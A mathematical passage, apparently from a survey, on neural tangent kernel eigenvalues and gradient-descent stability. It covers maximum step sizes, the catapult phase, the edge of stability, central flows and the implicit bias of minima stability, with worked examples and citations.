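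The limit of G/m differs from the earlier matrix because it lacks the terms from the first layer's weights and the biases, whose contributions to G do not grow with the width. The first layer of a very wide standard network therefore contributes little to fitting the data.

### A test of the predicted maximum step size

In *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, Yang and Salman (2019) tested whether the infinite-width kernel predicts the largest step size at which training does not diverge. For fully connected networks, this kernel depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. If all inputs have the same length, the kernel is a function Φ(c) of the cosine c of that angle.

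Random inputs in high dimension are nearly orthogonal, so almost all off-diagonal entries of G are close to Φ(0). For a large sample and Φ(0) > 0, the top eigenvector is then nearly constant across examples, and the sharpness λmax/N is close to Φ(0). GD should diverge when η exceeds 2/Φ(0). (Yang and Salman use the averaged loss without the factor ½, so their formula is 1/Φ(0).)

They varied the depth, the activation function (ReLU or erf) and the variances of the weights and biases, and used binary search to find the largest step size at which SGD did not diverge in each case. The inputs came from three artificial distributions in 128 dimensions, and from MNIST and CIFAR-10 after centring the images and scaling them to equal length.

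When Yang and Salman trained only the last layer, the prediction was very accurate, even on the real images. That model is linear in the trained weights, so its kernel cannot change, and the test mainly checks the infinite-width formula. When they trained all layers, the measured step sizes still correlated strongly with the predictions but were usually larger, especially for deep networks. They expected the formula to be too cautious, because a larger step may only push the network out of the regime where the kernel is constant. They conclude that half the predicted value should always be safe. The predictions were less accurate when the images were preprocessed in other ways.

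By the theorem of Chemnitz and Engel, if GD converges to an interpolating minimum with a step size η above the initial limit, the sharpness there must be at most 2/η, so λmax must have fallen during training. The step sizes above this limit in the full-training runs are therefore indirect evidence that the kernel changed.

### What the smallest eigenvalue does

The smallest eigenvalue has no influence on whether GD is stable at a minimum, but it can guarantee that there is a minimum nearby. With S the matrix of output gradients, the gradient of the loss is (1/N)Sr, so

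‖∇L‖² = (1/N²) rᵀGr ≥ (λmin/N²)‖r‖² = (2λmin/N) L.

This is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality. Wherever λmin is positive, the gradient can vanish only if the loss is zero, so there are no saddle points or bad local minima. For the summed loss, the constant is 2λmin, as in *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Nguyen, Mondelli and Montufar, 2020).

Under gradient flow, L decreases at the rate ‖∇L‖², so it falls at least as fast as exp(−2λmin t/N). The inequality also limits how far the parameters travel. Since

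d√L/dt = −‖∇L‖²/(2√L) ≤ −½√(2λmin/N) · ‖∇L‖,

the total length of the path is at most

√(2N L(θ₀)/λmin) = ‖r₀‖/√λmin.

Suppose that λmin is at least some λ > 0 everywhere within distance ‖r₀‖/√λ of the start. Then the flow stays in this ball and converges to an interpolating minimum. The kernel may change, as long as its smallest eigenvalue stays at least λ.

GD with finite steps also needs the curvature in the region to be at most some bound c. If η ≤ 1/c, each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − ηλmin/N. In a wide network, both conditions are easy to meet because G barely changes over the distance GD has to travel.

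This bound often predicts much slower training than actually occurs. Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, trained a five-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The loss fell quickly, while the curve predicted from λmin was almost flat. The bound assumes that the whole residual lies along the slowest mode. Marreddy and Liu also measured the residual in a convolutional and a fully connected network trained on all of CIFAR-10. Apart from the top few modes, its squared component along an eigenvector was roughly proportional to the eigenvalue, and that of the labels to the square of the eigenvalue. The slow modes therefore carry little of the error. An estimate that uses this pattern and all the eigenvalues closely matched the measured loss curve.

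### How wide the network has to be

G is an N by N matrix of rank at most D, so λmin can be positive only if the network has at least as many parameters as training examples. In the infinite-width limit, Jacot and colleagues proved that λmin is positive if the inputs are distinct and have length 1, the network has at least one hidden layer, and the activation function is Lipschitz and not a polynomial.

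For finite networks, Nguyen and colleagues proved that λmin of a deep ReLU network at a random start is of the same order as its upper bound if a single hidden layer, in any position, has about N units up to logarithmic factors. The other layers can be much narrower, and the network can even have bottlenecks. The inputs must be random draws from a distribution without heavy tails, and their number can grow at most polynomially with the input dimension. Making G so close to its limit that λmin cannot reach zero would take far more units. All N² entries would have to be accurate to about λmin/N, which takes about N⁴ units in every layer with the convergence rate available to Nguyen and colleagues.

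The proof for the infinite-width case splits the kernel into one positive semidefinite matrix per layer. The smallest eigenvalue of the whole is at least the sum of the smallest eigenvalues of the matrices Cₗ, so one well-conditioned layer is sufficient. (The 2022 version of the paper corrects two lemmas in the original proof for finite widths.)

Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar (*Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data*, 2024) removed the assumption about the distribution of the inputs. They also describe a 2022 result by Bombari and co-authors that requires even fewer neurons. For smooth activations and inputs of dimension at least about √N, about √N neurons are enough, which gives roughly N parameters, the minimum possible.

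Their own theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer and inputs of length 1, where any two inputs are at least δ apart, even after changing the sign of one. If the width is at least of order N·n³/δ², up to logarithmic factors, then λmin is at least of order δ²/n³. It is also at most of order δ′, the smallest distance between two inputs. For N random points on a sphere in n dimensions, λmin lies between about N^(−4/(n−1)) and N^(−2/(n−1)). In three dimensions, these bounds are 1/N² and 1/N. If n is at least of order log N, λmin does not shrink as N grows, apart from logarithmic factors.

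Later work refines these conditions. *Data Uniformity Improves Training Efficiency and More* (2025) proves that the smallest eigenvalue is positive for almost every choice of N inputs. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) assumes that the covariance matrix of the outputs, one of the terms in the kernel, is positive definite, and gives an explicit lower bound for it.

*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash et al., 2026) sharpens the bound at random initialization for deep networks with smooth activations that are bounded in the last hidden layer. The required width is about N/λ₁, up to logarithmic factors, where λ₁ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel of first-layer activations. If the inputs are random points on a sphere and N is polynomial in the dimension, λ₁ is bounded below by a constant, so the width is again about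 N.

Tsipory and colleagues also prove that λmin stays positive during training without requiring the weights to stay near their starting values. Their proof covers gradient flow with added noise and weight regularisation, and it needs a width of about (N/λ₁)². In their experiments, the output gradients changed noticeably during training. Because of the noise, the expected loss falls to a positive floor instead of zero. For networks with one hidden layer, they prove that the loss converges to zero if the noise is eventually removed.

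### Near-duplicate inputs and depth

Two nearly identical inputs make λmin small in any network. If g₁ and g₂ are their output gradients, applying G to the vector with entries 1/√2 and −1/√2 on the two examples gives

λmin ≤ ½‖g₁ − g₂‖².

Marreddy and Liu calculate the size of this effect for infinitely wide ReLU networks with h hidden layers. If two inputs have length 1 and differ by a small angle θ, the cosine between their gradients is about 1 − hθ/(2π), so the gradients of similar inputs differ more in deeper networks. If both gradients have squared length κ, λmin is at most about κhθ/(2π). For θ = 0.01, this is 0.0016κ with one hidden layer and 0.016κ with ten.

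How far GD has to move the parameters also depends on the targets. In the linearised network, the distance from θ₀ to the nearest exact solution is √(r₀ᵀG⁻¹r₀). If the network starts with equal outputs on the two inputs and their targets differ by Δ, this difference adds πΔ²/(κhθ) to the squared distance. When similar inputs have similar targets, Δ is proportional to θ and this term is negligible. If someone mislabels one of the two inputs, so that Δ = 1, the term is 314/κ at θ = 0.01 and h = 1. The parameters then have to move about 18 times as far as they would to correct an error of 1 on a single example.

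As depth grows, the kernel of a ReLU network tends to a matrix that no longer depends on the inputs. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, prove that for distinct inputs of length 1 and no biases, the infinite-width kernel divided by its diagonal value κ tends to 1 on the diagonal and ¼ elsewhere:

G ≈ κ(¾I + ¼ · all-ones matrix).

A short calculation explains the ¼. Scale the recursion so that Θₗ is l on the diagonal. The correlation ρₗ between the activations of two inputs rises towards 1 with depth, with 1 − ρₗ ≈ 9π²/(2l²). The derivative factor is then about 1 − 3/l, and the recursion becomes

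Θₗ₊₁ ≈ (1 − 3/l)Θₗ + 1,

which Θₗ = l/4 solves exactly.

The approach to the limit is slow. The table follows the recursion for 100 mutually orthogonal inputs, with depth counted in layers of weights.

| Depth | Off-diagonal entry of G/κ | λmax/κ | GD limit 2N/λmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 16.8 | 11.9/κ |
| 4 | 0.27 | 27.2 | 7.3/κ |
| 10 | 0.32 | 32.2 | 6.2/κ |
| Infinite | 0.25 | 25.75 | 7.8/κ |

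The off-diagonal entry rises above ¼ before it comes back down. Similar inputs need even more depth to approach the limit, much more than 1/√(1 − ρ₂) layers, which is about 140 for two inputs at an angle of 0.01.

In the limit, λmin is ¾κ and the ratio λmax/λmin is about N/3, so a deep ReLU network with this scaling remains trainable. *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) measures trainability by this ratio and shows that it instead grows exponentially with depth if the initial weights are so small that the network contracts differences between inputs.

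The diagonal value κ depends on the depth d and the scaling. With the usual variance factor of 2 for ReLU weights, each layer contributes equally to κ, so κ is proportional to d and the limits in the table fall like 1/d. Without this factor, κ is proportional to d/2^(d−1), and the allowed step size grows almost exponentially with d.

### Consequences for stability

Changing a symmetric matrix moves each eigenvalue by at most the norm of the change. Under the conditions of Lee and colleagues, these theorems therefore imply that λmax and λmin at the minimum GD reaches differ from their starting values by at most about 1/√m. It follows that the GD limit there is nearly the same as at the start. The mean-square limit for SGD is also nearly the same, because it depends continuously on G while λmin is positive.

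In the strict infinite-width limit, all minima that GD can reach from a given start thus have the same sharpness, so stability does not affect which one it reaches. That depends only on the starting point. Each update of the linearised network is a linear combination of the initial gradients gᵢ, so GD ends at the exact solution nearest to θ₀, which is θ₀ − SG⁻¹r₀. The step size affects only the speed of convergence. The same holds for SGD at every batch size if it converges and G stays constant, although the theorem covers only GD.

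A wide version of the hyperbola example shows how this fits with the large differences in sharpness along M. Take

f = (1/√m) Σⱼ uⱼvⱼ

with one training example and target 1. The kernel is the number G = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/m. With standard normal weights, G starts at about 2, give or take 2/√m. The minima of this model include some with G = 2/√m and others with G as large as one likes. One GD step with residual r changes G by exactly

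(ηr/m)(ηrG − 4f),

which is of order 1/m.

For m = 10,000, G starts within a few hundredths of 2, and the flattest minima have G = 0.02. If the output starts at 0, the nearest minimum is about 0.7 away in parameter space, and the flattest ones are at least 125 away. At η = 0.5, every minimum with G < 4 is stable, but GD from a random start ends where G is close to 2. Stability would affect where GD ends only for η close to 1 or above, where the minima near the start become unstable. Steps that large can push the network out of the kernel regime.

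In an infinitely wide, fully connected network, the kernel of an input with itself depends only on the input's length. If all inputs have equal length, every diagonal entry of G therefore equals the same number κ, and the equal-norm argument gives a step-size limit of exactly 2/κ for single-example SGD. For images that have been centred and scaled to equal length, this limit can be calculated from κ alone.

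For the deep ReLU kernel with N = 100, λmax is κ(¾ + 25) = 25.75κ, so the GD limit is 200/(25.75κ) ≈ 7.8/κ, almost four times the single-example limit. The condition of Lee and colleagues would allow up to 7.5/κ, although their proof does not cover ReLU. Because this kernel treats all examples alike, one can solve the mean-square recursion exactly for every batch size:

| Batch size | Mean-square limit |
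|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0/κ |
| 2 | 3.7/κ |
| 4 | 6.0/κ |
| 10 | 7.5/κ |
| 100 (GD) | 7.8/κ |

At batch size 10, the SGD limit is already within about 3% of the GD limit, as expected for a kernel with one dominant eigenvalue. As the number of examples N grows, the GD limit rises only to 8/κ, because λmax grows in proportion to N.

At finite width, the diagonal entries differ from one another by about 1/√m, so by the earlier bounds in terms of the largest and the mean diagonal entry, 2/κ is accurate to a relative error of about 1/√m.

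## What happens when the kernel changes during training

Lee and colleagues' proof that G stays close to its starting value covers only step sizes below 2N/(λmin + λmax). Above 2N/λmax the linearised network diverges, but Yang and Salman found that real networks often train successfully at such step sizes. They can do so because large steps change the kernel, even when the network is very wide.

### The catapult in a wide network

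Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, worked this out for a network with one hidden layer of m units and no activation function, f(x) = (1/√m) v·(ux). With a single training example x = 1, this is the wide version of the hyperbola from the previous section, whose kernel G = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/m starts near 2. If the target is 0, the residual is f itself, and one GD step gives two exact equations, the second of which is the earlier formula for the change in G:

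fₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηGₜ + η²fₜ²/m) fₜ

Gₜ₊₁ = Gₜ + (ηfₜ²/m)(ηGₜ − 4).

At the start f is of order 1, so the terms with 1/m are tiny. If η < 2/G₀, the output shrinks immediately, the kernel changes by only about 1/m in total, and the network behaves like its linearisation. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the lazy phase.

In the catapult phase, where η is between 2/G₀ and 4/G₀, the output at first changes sign and grows in magnitude at each step, as the linear theory predicts. Once f² is comparable to m, the change in G is no longer small, and it is negative because ηG < 4. G then falls until the step size is stable again, and the loss drops to zero. The table shows this for a network with m = 1,000, G₀ = 2 and f₀ = 1 at η = 1.25, where stability requires G < 1.6.

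| Step | Output f | Loss | Kernel G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 2.5 | 1.99 |
| 4 | 4.86 | 12 | 1.96 |
| 6 | 9.12 | 42 | 1.82 |
| 7 | −10.5 | 55 | 1.64 |
| 8 | 9.25 | 43 | 1.38 |
| 9 | −5.43 | 15 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 2.01 | 2.0 | 1.04 |
| 12 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 1.02 |

The loss rises 110-fold in seven steps and is close to zero five steps later. It starts to fall while G is still slightly above 1.6, because the term η²f²/m also reduces the growth factor. The kernel ends well below the stability limit, at about half its starting value.

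If η > 4/G₀, the kernel grows whenever f is not zero, the output grows even faster, and training diverges. If η < 4/G₀, each step lowers G by at least (4 − ηG₀)ηf²/m. Since G cannot become negative, the sum of f² over all steps is finite, and the loss tends to zero. The limit 4/G₀ is therefore exact for this model. The same factor of 4 appeared for the hyperbola uv = 1, where GD started next to a minimum with u² + v² > 4/η almost always diverges.

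For N examples, Lewkowycz and colleagues replace G by λmax/N (their kernel includes the factor 1/N). The error grows fastest along the top eigenvector of the kernel and soon lies almost entirely in that direction. The equations for the error along this eigenvector and for λmax/N then have nearly the same form as the two above, with the same three phases.

Lewkowycz and colleagues tested the prediction with plain SGD on a ReLU network with three hidden layers, trained on MNIST, and on a large residual network trained on CIFAR-10. At step sizes below 2N/λmax, with λmax computed from the kernel at the start, the top eigenvalue stayed constant. Between 2N/λmax and 4N/λmax, it fell below 2N/η, and the accompanying rise in the loss lasted fewer than ten steps. The broad pattern thus carries over to nonlinear networks, but the largest usable step size was higher than in the model, at about 12N/λmax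 for ReLU networks. They suggest that ReLU may provide an additional way of reducing curvature, but the number 12 is empirical and they have no derivation of it.

### Why infinite width and long training cannot be exchanged

The catapult is consistent with the theorems that the kernel stays constant in the infinite-width limit, because the two results take the limits in different orders. Suppose that ηG₀ is between 2 and 4. If we fix the number of steps and let m grow, the terms with 1/m vanish, G stays at G₀, and f is multiplied by 1 − ηG₀ at each step. If we then let the number of steps grow, f diverges. If we instead fix m and let the number of steps grow, f tends to zero for every m.

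The output must grow from order 1 to order √m before the kernel responds, which takes about

½ log m / log(ηG₀ − 1)

steps. In the example above this is 8.5 steps for m = 1,000 and 17 for a million units. After seven steps, the kernel of the wider network is still 2.00. To see the catapult in the limit, one therefore has to let the number of steps grow like log m. This is so slow that in practice the catapult happens within the first hundred steps or so.

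After the catapult, f is again of order 1 and the kernel hardly changes. Lewkowycz and colleagues linearised a ReLU network on 512 MNIST images after ten steps instead of at the start, and this linear model matched the full network's accuracy for step sizes up to about 4N/λmax. So a wide network trained with a large step can end in a kernel regime, with a different, flatter kernel than it started with.

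### The edge of stability

At ordinary width the kernel also changes when the step size is stable at the start. Jeremy Cohen and co-workers made the first systematic observations of this in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021). They found that the sharpness usually rises while training is stable, and called this progressive sharpening. When they trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 using GD with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of about 2,228, so GD would need a step size below 0.0009 to stay stable throughout. Progressive sharpening was weaker in wider networks, which is consistent with the constant-kernel theory.

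Their main example is a tanh network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. At η = 0.01 the sharpness reached 2/η = 200, and GD began to oscillate along the top eigenvector of the Hessian with growing amplitude. After about 215 steps the loss spiked, but GD did not diverge. The sharpness then hovered at or just above 200, while the loss sometimes rose over short stretches but fell over long ones.

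To check that the step size was holding the sharpness down, they cut η from 2/200 to 2/300 at step 6,000 of another run. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new threshold of 300.

Near an exact fit with the squared loss, the sharpness is close to λmax/N, so this also applies to the kernel. Kopitkov and Indelman had already plotted a top kernel eigenvalue that stayed flat at this threshold in 2020. With cross-entropy, the top kernel eigenvalue keeps growing late in training while the sharpness falls.

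### Self-stabilisation

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why GD does not diverge. Write s(θ) for the sharpness and w for the top eigenvector of the Hessian, and suppose that GD is displaced by x along w from a reference point. To third order, the gradient at the displaced point is

∇L + x·s·w + ½x²∇s,

with every quantity taken at the reference point. The middle term produces the oscillation. The last term has the same sign whether x is positive or negative, so it does not cancel as x alternates. It moves the parameters by −(ηx²/2)∇s at each step, which is a gradient step on the sharpness.

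As in the noisy version of Liao and colleagues, let y be the excess of the sharpness over 2/η, α = −∇L·∇s the upward push from ordinary training, and β = ‖∇s‖² the strength of the downward pull. Ignoring smaller terms,

xₜ₊₁ = −(1 + ηyₜ)xₜ and yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η(α − βxₜ²/2).

While x is small, the sharpness rises and eventually passes 2/η. The oscillation then grows until x² exceeds 2α/β, and the sharpness starts to fall. Once the sharpness is below 2/η, the oscillation dies away and the cycle starts again. If |x| and y changed continuously, they would follow the equations of a predator–prey model, with closed cycles around the point |x| = √(2α/β), y = 0. Linearising around that point shows that small cycles last about 4.4/(η√α) steps. In experiments, the cycles shrank towards this point after a few rounds.

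In the remaining directions GD continues to reduce the loss. Damian and colleagues showed that GD stays close to projected gradient descent, which minimises the loss while keeping the sharpness at most 2/η. Their theorem bounds the distance between the two paths and gives the excess loss as x²/η, up to smaller terms. The theorem covers on the order of 1/(η√α) steps, about the length of one cycle, so it does not prove convergence. It also assumes that α is positive, that only one eigenvalue is near 2/η, and that the higher derivatives are suitably bounded.

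The predictions matched a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small transformer, all trained with the squared loss. With the logistic loss, the fourth derivative was sometimes too large, so Damian and colleagues needed a modified version of the theory. The theory explains why the sharpness stops rising at 2/η, but it assumes progressive sharpening.

### Central flows

More than one eigenvalue usually reaches 2/η, and the oscillations then interact in a complicated, often chaotic way. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore follow only the average path. With a single unstable direction, the average of x is zero and the average of x² is some number σ². Averaging the gradient above gives the flow

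dθ/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇s).

When the sharpness is at 2/η and gradient flow would raise it further, only σ² = 2α/β keeps it there, and the flow follows the component of −∇L orthogonal to ∇s. This value of σ² is the square of the amplitude at the centre of Damian and colleagues' cycles. When the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the flow is ordinary gradient flow.

When several directions are unstable, a covariance matrix replaces σ². Cohen and colleagues require that it keep every Hessian eigenvalue at or below 2/η, that it act only on directions whose Hessian eigenvalue equals 2/η, and that it have no negative eigenvalues itself. These conditions determine the matrix uniquely and allow a direction to leave the edge of stability. The loss never increases along the flow. Because GD oscillates, its average loss exceeds the loss on the flow by the trace of the covariance matrix divided by η.

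In a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01, the top eigenvalue reached 2/η = 200 near step 2,900 and the second near step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to GD in parameter space throughout and predicted the size of the oscillations in each direction, while gradient flow moved steadily away from GD.

The flow's derivation is heuristic, so the evidence for it is these numerical matches. They get worse at very large step sizes and after large loss spikes, and the flow is less accurate for cross-entropy than for squared loss. It also assumes that training starts out stable, so it does not describe the catapult.

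In the flow, the step size sets both the speed of training and the region that GD may visit. On M the gradient is zero, so α and σ² are zero, and every interpolating minimum with sharpness at most 2/η is a fixed point of the flow, which agrees with the linear test.

### The eigenvectors of the kernel

The edge of stability limits λmax, but the rest of the kernel continues to change. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, measured how well the kernel fits the targets with the number

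yᵀGy/(‖y‖²‖G‖),

where ‖G‖ is the Frobenius norm. It is large when the target vector y lies mostly along the leading eigenvectors of G. They trained a two-layer linear network on 200 artificial examples, and a four-layer fully connected network and a vision transformer on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. Training ran to the same loss at several step sizes. Larger steps led to higher alignment, and y shifted towards the leading eigenvectors.

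Most of the increase in alignment came while the sharpness was falling. In the fully connected network at η = 0.1, alignment rose by 0.0048 per step during six steps of falling sharpness, then fell by 0.0014 per step during the next fifteen, when the sharpness rose. The central flow reproduced the effect of the step size. When Jiang and colleagues switched from the central flow to plain gradient flow at several points in a run, the alignment was lower. Since the two flows differ only in the sharpness penalty, this is good evidence that the penalty causes the extra alignment.

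The two-layer linear network shows how. After a short time, its second layer has length c, and its first layer responds to the N examples with a vector h, so the outputs are ch and the kernel is

G = c²XᵀX + hhᵀ,

where X holds the inputs as columns. With one dominant eigenvalue λ_X of XᵀX, the sharpness is about c²λ_X/N. Jiang and colleagues proved that while the sharpness is above 2/η and falling, c² decreases and ‖h‖² increases. The increase comes from a term proportional to η², which gradient flow does not have. If the loss after a spike is no higher than before it, the ratio ‖h‖²/c² is larger at the end of the episode. Since h is then almost parallel to y, the target has moved towards the leading eigenvectors.

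The same formula gives the effect of the step size on the final kernel. An exact solution has h = y/c, so G = c²XᵀX + yyᵀ/c². If the sharpness ends near 2/η, c² is about 2N/(ηλ_X), so doubling η halves the part of the kernel that comes from the inputs and doubles the part from the targets. This calculation depends on the weights having rank one and on a single dominant eigenvalue, as Jiang and colleagues assume.

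### Motion along and across the minima

Near M itself the loss gradient vanishes, so there is no progressive sharpening and only the pull towards flatter minima remains. MacDonald, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Rates for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, analysed this case for a single training example with one output, where M has only one normal direction. They describe each point near M by the nearest point a on M and the signed distance z from it. Expanding the gradient around a gives, for one GD step,

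a ↦ a − (ηz²/2)∇s(a)

z ↦ (1 − ηs(a))z − (η/2)l₃z²,

up to terms of order z³. Here ∇s is the gradient of the sharpness along M, and l₃ and l₄ are the third and fourth derivatives of the loss in the normal direction. The point a thus performs gradient descent on the sharpness, with a step size proportional to z².

The terms of order z³ matter for the motion across M, because when ηs is close to 2 the linear factor is close to −1 and hardly changes the size of z. A further change of coordinates removes the z² term and turns the motion across M into

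z ↦ (1 − ηs(a))z + z³.

Such a simplified form of a dynamical system is called a normal form. The change of coordinates needs

C = (ηl₃/2)² − ηl₄/6 > 0,

and rescales z by approximately √C. At η = 2/s this is Gan's product-stability condition, applied along the normal. In the normal form, if ηs is slightly above 2, small oscillations grow and large ones shrink, so they settle at an amplitude of about √(ηs − 2).

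The convergence theorems have further hypotheses:

- the output is analytic near M and its gradient is nonzero there;
- one minimum is locally the flattest, and the sharpness is strongly convex along M around it, with equal curvature in all directions at the minimum itself;
- a line segment through this minimum, orthogonal to M, is mapped into itself by GD.

MacDonald and colleagues proved that products of several scalar parameters with a nonzero target satisfy all of them. The hyperbola is the simplest example.

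Let s* be the sharpness of the flattest minimum, and start close to it.

In the subcritical case (η < 2/s\*), if the nearby minima are unstable at the start, the oscillation lowers the sharpness to the stable range within O(1/z₀²) steps, for fixed sharpness values. GD then converges exponentially, generally to a minimum that is not the flattest.

**Critical, η = 2/s\*.** GD converges to the flattest minimum, and the distances along and across M both decrease like 1/√t.

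In the supercritical case, where η is slightly above 2/s\*, the position along M converges exponentially to the flattest minimum, but GD keeps oscillating across M between two points whose distance from M is proportional to √(ηs\* − 2).

### The three regimes for uv = 1

For the hyperbola one can follow the motion along M exactly. With r = uv − 1, a GD step gives

uₜ₊₁² − vₜ₊₁² = (1 − η²rₜ²)(uₜ² − vₜ²).

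The imbalance u² − v² identifies a point on each branch of M, and the sharpness there is √((u² − v²)² + 4). As long as η²r² < 2, each step with a nonzero error shrinks the imbalance by an amount that depends on the squared error, which moves GD towards (1, 1). Whether GD gets there depends on whether the sum of the squared errors is finite.

| η | Error uv − 1 | Imbalance u² − v² | End point |
|---|---|---|---|
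| 0.9 | eventually shrinks exponentially | stops at a nonzero value | a minimum with sharpness between 2 and 2.22 |
| 1 | alternates, size about 1/√(2t) | about √(2/t) | (1, 1) |
| 1.05 | alternates between −0.238 and 0.190 | shrinks by about 5% per step | oscillation around (1, 1) |

Suppose η = 0.9 and GD starts near the minimum (1.414, 0.707), with imbalance u² − v² = 1.5 and uv = 1.1. The sharpness of that minimum is 2.5, above the stability limit 2/η ≈ 2.22. The error changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude, reaching −0.33 at step 7. By step 10 the imbalance has fallen to 0.94, and the minimum with that imbalance is stable, so the error then shrinks toward zero. GD ends at an imbalance of about 0.71 and a sharpness of about 2.12.

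At η = 1, the error decreases more slowly away from the line u = v than on it, because the sharpness of the nearby minima is still slightly above 2, which sustains the oscillation. On the line, the error is about 1/(2√t). At (1, 1), C = 4, and the normal form reproduces both rates.

At η = 1.05 it predicts an oscillation of about 0.15 on either side of M. The exact orbit reaches 0.13 on the outer side and 0.18 on the inner side.

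### Many examples and the repaired proof

MacDonald and Vidal extended the theory to any number N of training examples. There are then N normal directions, and near the flattest minima only the top one has a factor close to −1. The components along the others shrink exponentially, so after a change of coordinates the motion along M and along the top direction no longer depends on them. This reduces the problem to the case of one normal direction.

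The flattest minima also need not be isolated. In matrix factorisation, where the model is a product of weight matrices and each entry of the target matrix is an output, the flattest minima form a surface F inside M. The theory then requires the sharpness to increase quadratically with distance from F along M. The top eigenvalue must be separate from the others near F, and the coefficient that replaces C must be positive on F and have zero derivative there. The condition on the invariant line must hold at every point of F. MacDonald and Vidal proved that these hypotheses hold for matrix factorisation of any depth, provided the target has full rank and a single largest singular value, and no layer is narrower than the output. The three regimes and their rates carry over.

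They also found an error in the proof of the 2025 normal form. The last change of coordinates relied on a classical theorem about one-dimensional maps, which treats the position along M as fixed, but the position moves by an amount proportional to z² at each step. A rescaling of z that depends on the position therefore changes slightly during the step, which adds a z³ term of the same order as the one being simplified. The rescaling must satisfy a partial differential equation that becomes singular exactly at the flattest minima, because the gradient of the sharpness vanishes there.

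MacDonald and Vidal proved that this equation has a suitable solution, but one less smooth than the original argument assumed. The 2025 proof of the critical regime used a theorem about analytic maps and so no longer worked, and they replaced it with a Lyapunov function argument. They also enlarged the region of starting points in the supercritical result, so that it no longer shrinks to nothing as η approaches 2/s*.

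### Where GD can end and how it gets there

The linear test of Chemnitz and Engel determines which minima can be limits of GD, and each mechanism above moves GD towards points that pass it. At η = 0.9 on the hyperbola, every minimum with sharpness below 2.22 passes the test. In the run above, the transient oscillation leads GD to one with sharpness 2.12.

The linear test is inconclusive for the point (1, 1) at η = 1, where μ = 0, but the normal form settles this case. By the critical-regime theorem, GD converges to (1, 1) from every nearby start that is not already on M, so the point belongs to the support of the limit.

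The gap between the final sharpness and 2/η depends on the model. In the catapult example, the final sharpness is 1.02 and 2/η is 1.6. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that matrix factorisation often leaves such a gap, while neural networks usually end with sharpness just below 2/η. They constructed a simple function that behaves like the neural networks, and proved that GD on it ends with sharpness close to 2/η for a large region of starting points.

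The theorems on motion along M apply only once GD is close to the flattest minima. MacDonald and Vidal believe that the theorems describe only the final phase of the edge of stability. They don't cover how GD first gets close to these minima, or what happens at larger step sizes, where other work has found chaos and oscillations between more than two points.

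## What stability implies about the learned function

On the hyperbola uv = 1, a larger step size changes which weights GD can end with but does not change the predictions. In other models, some functions have only sharp parametrisations, so a large step size rules them out. Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, proved this for small ReLU networks with one input.

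### The rescaling objection

A ReLU unit with a single input x adds vσ(wx + b) to the output. Multiplying w and b by some c > 0 and dividing v by c leaves the function unchanged, but it multiplies the derivative with respect to v by c and divides the derivatives with respect to w and b by c. Choosing c very large or very small can make the sharpness arbitrarily large. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, concluded that sharp minima can generalize as well as flat ones, and that a change of coordinates in parameter space can turn sharp minima into flat ones and vice versa.

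Rescaling can make a flat solution arbitrarily sharp without changing the function, so the sharpness of a single parameter vector is not a reliable guide to how well the network predicts. But Qiao and Wang (2025) argue in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* that rescaling cannot make a sharp solution arbitrarily flat. When a unit is rescaled by a factor c, its squared gradient norm on any one example has the form c²P + Q/c², which is at least 2√(PQ). Every function therefore has a lowest possible sharpness, and if this exceeds 2/η, GD with step size η cannot settle on any parametrisation of it.

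Changing coordinates also changes the algorithm. If w = 10z, the curvature in z is 100 times the curvature in w, and a GD step in z with step size η moves w as far as a GD step in w with step size 100η. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) notes that the gradient isn't invariant either, so the objection that curvature depends on the coordinates would apply equally to gradient-based training.

Another response is to define a sharpness that rescaling cannot change. *Minimum sharpness* (2021) uses the smallest trace of the Hessian over all rescalings. This measure correlated with the gap between training and test performance about as well as earlier invariant measures. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) uses an entropy instead, and treats invariance as necessary but not sufficient for predicting that gap. Where GD can converge depends on the ordinary sharpness at the end point, so neither measure determines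 it.

### Larger steps and smoother functions

Take a network with one input and one hidden layer,

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼσ(wⱼx + bⱼ) + v₀.

It is piecewise linear, with a knot wherever a unit switches on or off. Its second derivative f″ is zero except at the knots, where it is a spike whose weight is the change in slope. Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry proved that if an exact solution is linearly stable at step size η, and no knot lies on a training input, then

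∫ |f″(x)| ω(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½.

The left-hand side is the sum of the slope changes, each multiplied by the weight ω at its knot. Let X be a training input drawn at random. Then ω(x) is the smaller of

P(X > x)² · E[X − x | X > x] · √(1 + E[X | X > x]²)

and the corresponding expression for X < x. Outside the range of the data, ω is zero.

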